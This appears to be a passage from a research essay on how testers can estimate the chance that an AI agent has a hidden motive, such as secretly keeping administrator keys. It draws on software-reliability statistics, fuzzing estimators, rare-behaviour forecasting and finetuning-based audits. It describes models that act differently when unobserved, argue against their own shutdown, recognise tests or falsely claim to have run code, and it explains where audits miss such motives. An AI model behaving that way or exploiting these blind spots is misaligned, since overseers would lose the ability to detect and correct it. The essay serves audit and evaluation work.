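The calculation fails if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones. Suppose a search catches each of 19 planted motives with probability 0.99 but would catch a real one with probability 0.2. It will catch all 19 about 83% of the time, whether or not the model has a real motive. If it does so and finds no real motive, Mills's formula would give a fall in probability from 10% to 0.55%, when the correct figure is 8.2%. Planting more motives of the same kind would raise the reported confidence without making the search any better at finding real ones.

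Few AI experiments have planted enough motives for Mills's formula to give high confidence, even assuming that real motives are no harder to find than planted ones. Anthropic's audit caught all three of its planted saboteurs, which would give a confidence of 75% under that assumption.

### Three thousand clean runs

Testers can also count clean runs instead of planting faults. If an agent misbehaves with probability r in each run, it behaves well in n runs in a row with probability (1 − r)^n, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. After n clean runs, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%.

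The rule assumes that the judge never misses the behaviour and that the runs are independent. If the judge misses half of all cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If 3,000 runs consist of 300 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are only 300 independent observations and the limit is 1%. The administrator test by Azarm and colleagues used only forty different set-ups per model, which would put the limit at about 7%.

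Even a limit of 0.1% could allow many failures a day, because people use these systems so much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a company's agents do a million administrator jobs a day, 3,000 clean runs are compatible with the agents secretly keeping nearly 1,000 keys a day. Lowering the limit to one key a day would take three million clean runs.

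Aviation engineers have long faced this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

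AI developers can test faster, because they can run many copies at once and simulate a day's events in minutes. Butler and Finelli allowed for such accelerated testing. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. They warned that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This is a serious problem when testing motives, because the right verdict is often unclear.

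Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a number of hours without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean runs give an even chance of another 3,000 clean runs and a 0.3% chance of another million.

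This seems much gloomier than the formula at the start of this section, which can bring the probability of a motive close to zero. Littlewood and Strigini's observer assumes that the program fails at some rate, however low, while the earlier formula allows for the motive being absent. Both can be right about the same agent, since it may have no wish for access and still occasionally leave a key behind by mistake.

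Very strong assurance must therefore come mostly from something other than test runs that find nothing. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer's record as one source. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose previous eight models were free of the motive could claim a 90% probability that the ninth is too. But the developer would have to know that those eight were free of it, and the ninth would have to resemble them, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

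Removing the faults that testing reveals doesn't solve the problem either, because frequent faults tend to show up first and the rarer ones left behind take longer to find. In data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Developers who train away each bad behaviour they find can expect similar diminishing returns.

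### Ruling out small faults

Clean runs provide good evidence against faults that often cause failures, but little against faults that rarely do. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, proposed measuring separately whether a program is likely to have such "tiny" faults. They define *testability* as the probability that tests reveal a fault if one exists, and estimate it for each place in the program in three steps:

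1. **Execution.** They run the program on random inputs and record how often it reaches that place.
2. **Infection.** They put mutants there and count how often these change the program's internal data. In their example, 345 of 1,000 executions did, which gives 0.345.
3. **Propagation.** They overwrite a variable with a random value just after that place and count how often the output changes. In their example it changed 3 times out of 10, which gives 0.3.

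If the program reaches the place on a fifth of its inputs, a fault there should make roughly 0.2 × 0.345 × 0.3 = 2% of runs fail. A program with such a fault would pass 500 random tests less than once in 20,000 attempts. If every place in the program scored at least this high, 500 clean runs would be strong evidence that the program has no fault of the kind the mutants represent.

A tester could divide the sensitivity of a motivational search in the same way, by estimating how often a scenario gives the agent a chance to keep its access, how often a planted motive changes the agent's plans when it has that chance, and how often the changed plan leads to something the judge can see. These estimates would help show whether the scenarios or the oracle need fixing. Voas and Miller advise programmers to expose more of the internal data in each part of a program, since a fault may show there before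 it reaches the output. An agent's written reasoning can serve the same purpose if it reflects the agent's real plans.

Bertolino and Strigini agree that testability helps in interpreting clean tests, but reject the claim that more of it is always better, because a fault that shows easily in tests also causes more failures in use. Suppose two programs each have a 90% chance of containing a fault, which would make one run in 10,000 fail in program A and one run in 100 in program B. After 100 clean tests, B has a 23% chance of being free of faults and A has a 10% chance, but B's expected failure rate is still about 85 times as high. Likewise, a clean search is stronger evidence against bad motives in an agent whose bad motives would show easily, but that agent is more dangerous if the search misses one.

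### Estimating what the search has yet to see

The rule of three applies to a behaviour that the tester defined in advance. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, estimated the chance of seeing anything new, using methods from ecology. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as the path it takes through its code, as a species. If f₁ is the number of behaviours that occurred in exactly one of n runs, then

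chance that the next run shows something new ≈ f₁ / n.

This is the *Good–Turing estimator*. If each run shows one behaviour, exactly f₁ of the n runs showed something that none of the others did, so a run picked at random has probability f₁/n of being one of them. When n is large, the next run has nearly the same chance of showing something new, because it is compared with n other runs rather than n − 1.

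Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crash, but 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. A crash would count as a new behaviour, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input causes a crash. They apply only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files.

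Estimates of the total number of behaviours are less reliable. Böhme's figures after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400 paths, and his figures after 24 hours imply about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, more than the second estimate of the total.

To apply the method to the administrator agent, a tester would have to sort its runs into kinds. If 12 kinds of behaviour each occurred only once in 3,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind would be about 0.4%. But the estimate depends heavily on how the tester sorts the runs. An agent never writes the same text in two runs of a long job, so if any difference makes a new kind, every run is new and the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are finished and unfinished jobs, the estimate soon reaches zero, and a run in which the agent finishes the job but secretly keeps its key counts as a finished job.

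Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a search learns from its results, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

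The program that crashes on the word FUZZ shows how this happens. Once the fuzzer has found an input that begins with FUZ, about one change in 1,024 will complete the word. But a quarter of all changes affect only the last letter, and nearly all of these leave the program on the same path. Within a few runs, every path has occurred at least twice, so the estimated chance of finding a new path is zero.

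For searches that don't adapt, the estimate is usually too high instead. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a long, rarely used part of a program and reaches about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The usual estimator then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reach at least one piece of code no other run reached, which gives 3/100. In tests on real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the usual one's. Their method would also suit AI agents, since one unusual job can produce many unusual actions at once.

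A tester who has used an adaptive search can avoid its bias by ending the search, holding the method of generating scenarios constant, and drawing a fresh random sample. An estimate from that sample will be valid for scenarios generated by that method, but it won't cover situations the method never produces.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Jones and colleagues learn more from clean runs by measuring how close each came to failing. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that the model responds with the behaviour in question. A query with a probability of 1% will usually produce a clean answer, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

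They found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries rise in a regular way as the set grows. If Q(n) is the value that only one query in n exceeds, then −log(−log Q(n)) increases roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a small evaluation and extend it. For example, suppose one scenario in 100 makes the administrator agent keep its key with a probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 1%. The forecast is then:

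| Share of scenarios | Probability that the agent keeps its key |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 4.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | at least 13% (forecast) |

In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts. When no prompt in the small evaluation had made the model prefer the bad answer, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 18 points of a simpler method. Jones and colleagues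 caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect its behaviour in more open situations.

The forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, and they assume that the evaluation and later use involve the same kinds of queries. A model that recognises tests violates this assumption, as does an agent whose motive shows only when several conditions coincide. If the motive's elicitation probability is practically zero in every evaluation scenario, the highest elicitation probabilities measured come from ordinary mistakes, and extrapolating from them gives no information about the motive.

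Other researchers estimate very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) covers outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. It describes splitting such a probability into a product of larger ones, each the chance of getting from one level of a score to the next. For example, a probability of one in a billion can be split into three steps of one in 1,000, and a tester can measure each step with a few thousand samples. This method needs a score that rises as outputs get closer to the bad behaviour, and a search for a hidden motive may not have one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely prompts are to make twelve models consume extreme amounts of resources. The estimates varied substantially with the collection of prompts, so a figure for a rare behaviour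 means little unless the tester also states which situations it covers.

### A check that does not need the right scenario

Kane and colleagues' method, *limited-parameter finetuning*, can detect a behaviour without a scenario that triggers it. They train the model on examples of the suspected behaviour but let the training change only a small, random share of its adjustable weights. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it openly even under this restriction, while other models should need to change more weights. The score is the amount of the behaviour after restricted training divided by the amount after training all the adjustable weights.

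Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models, each with a bad habit that appeared only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, argued against its own shutdown. Ten standard attacks brought out the habits no more often in these models than in five harmless controls. But when they trained 5% of the weights on examples of each habit that never mentioned the missing review, every model with a habit showed it more strongly than its control did. This is encouraging for finding motives like the administrator agent's, which may show only when nobody is watching.

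They then compared the method with the prompt search behind the WeirdChat catalogue. That search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5% of the adjustable weights, the score was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

The agreement is useful because the two methods are likely to miss things for different reasons. A prompt search fails if it never tries the situation that triggers the behaviour, but limited-parameter finetuning doesn't need to find that situation. The two zeros still don't prove that Qwen lacks these tendencies. Both methods could have missed them, or the model's safety training might make it slow to learn drug recommendations whatever its hidden tendencies. Finetuning also requires examples of the suspected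 behaviour, so it can't find a motive nobody has thought of.

If the check had a sensitivity of 0.5 and its misses were independent of the search's, a second null result would lower the probability of a bad motive from 4.3% to 2.2%. But the method's real sensitivity is unknown. It succeeded with all seven screened AuditBench models, which gives a confidence of 88% by Mills's formula, but only for behaviours as conspicuous as those in the seven models.
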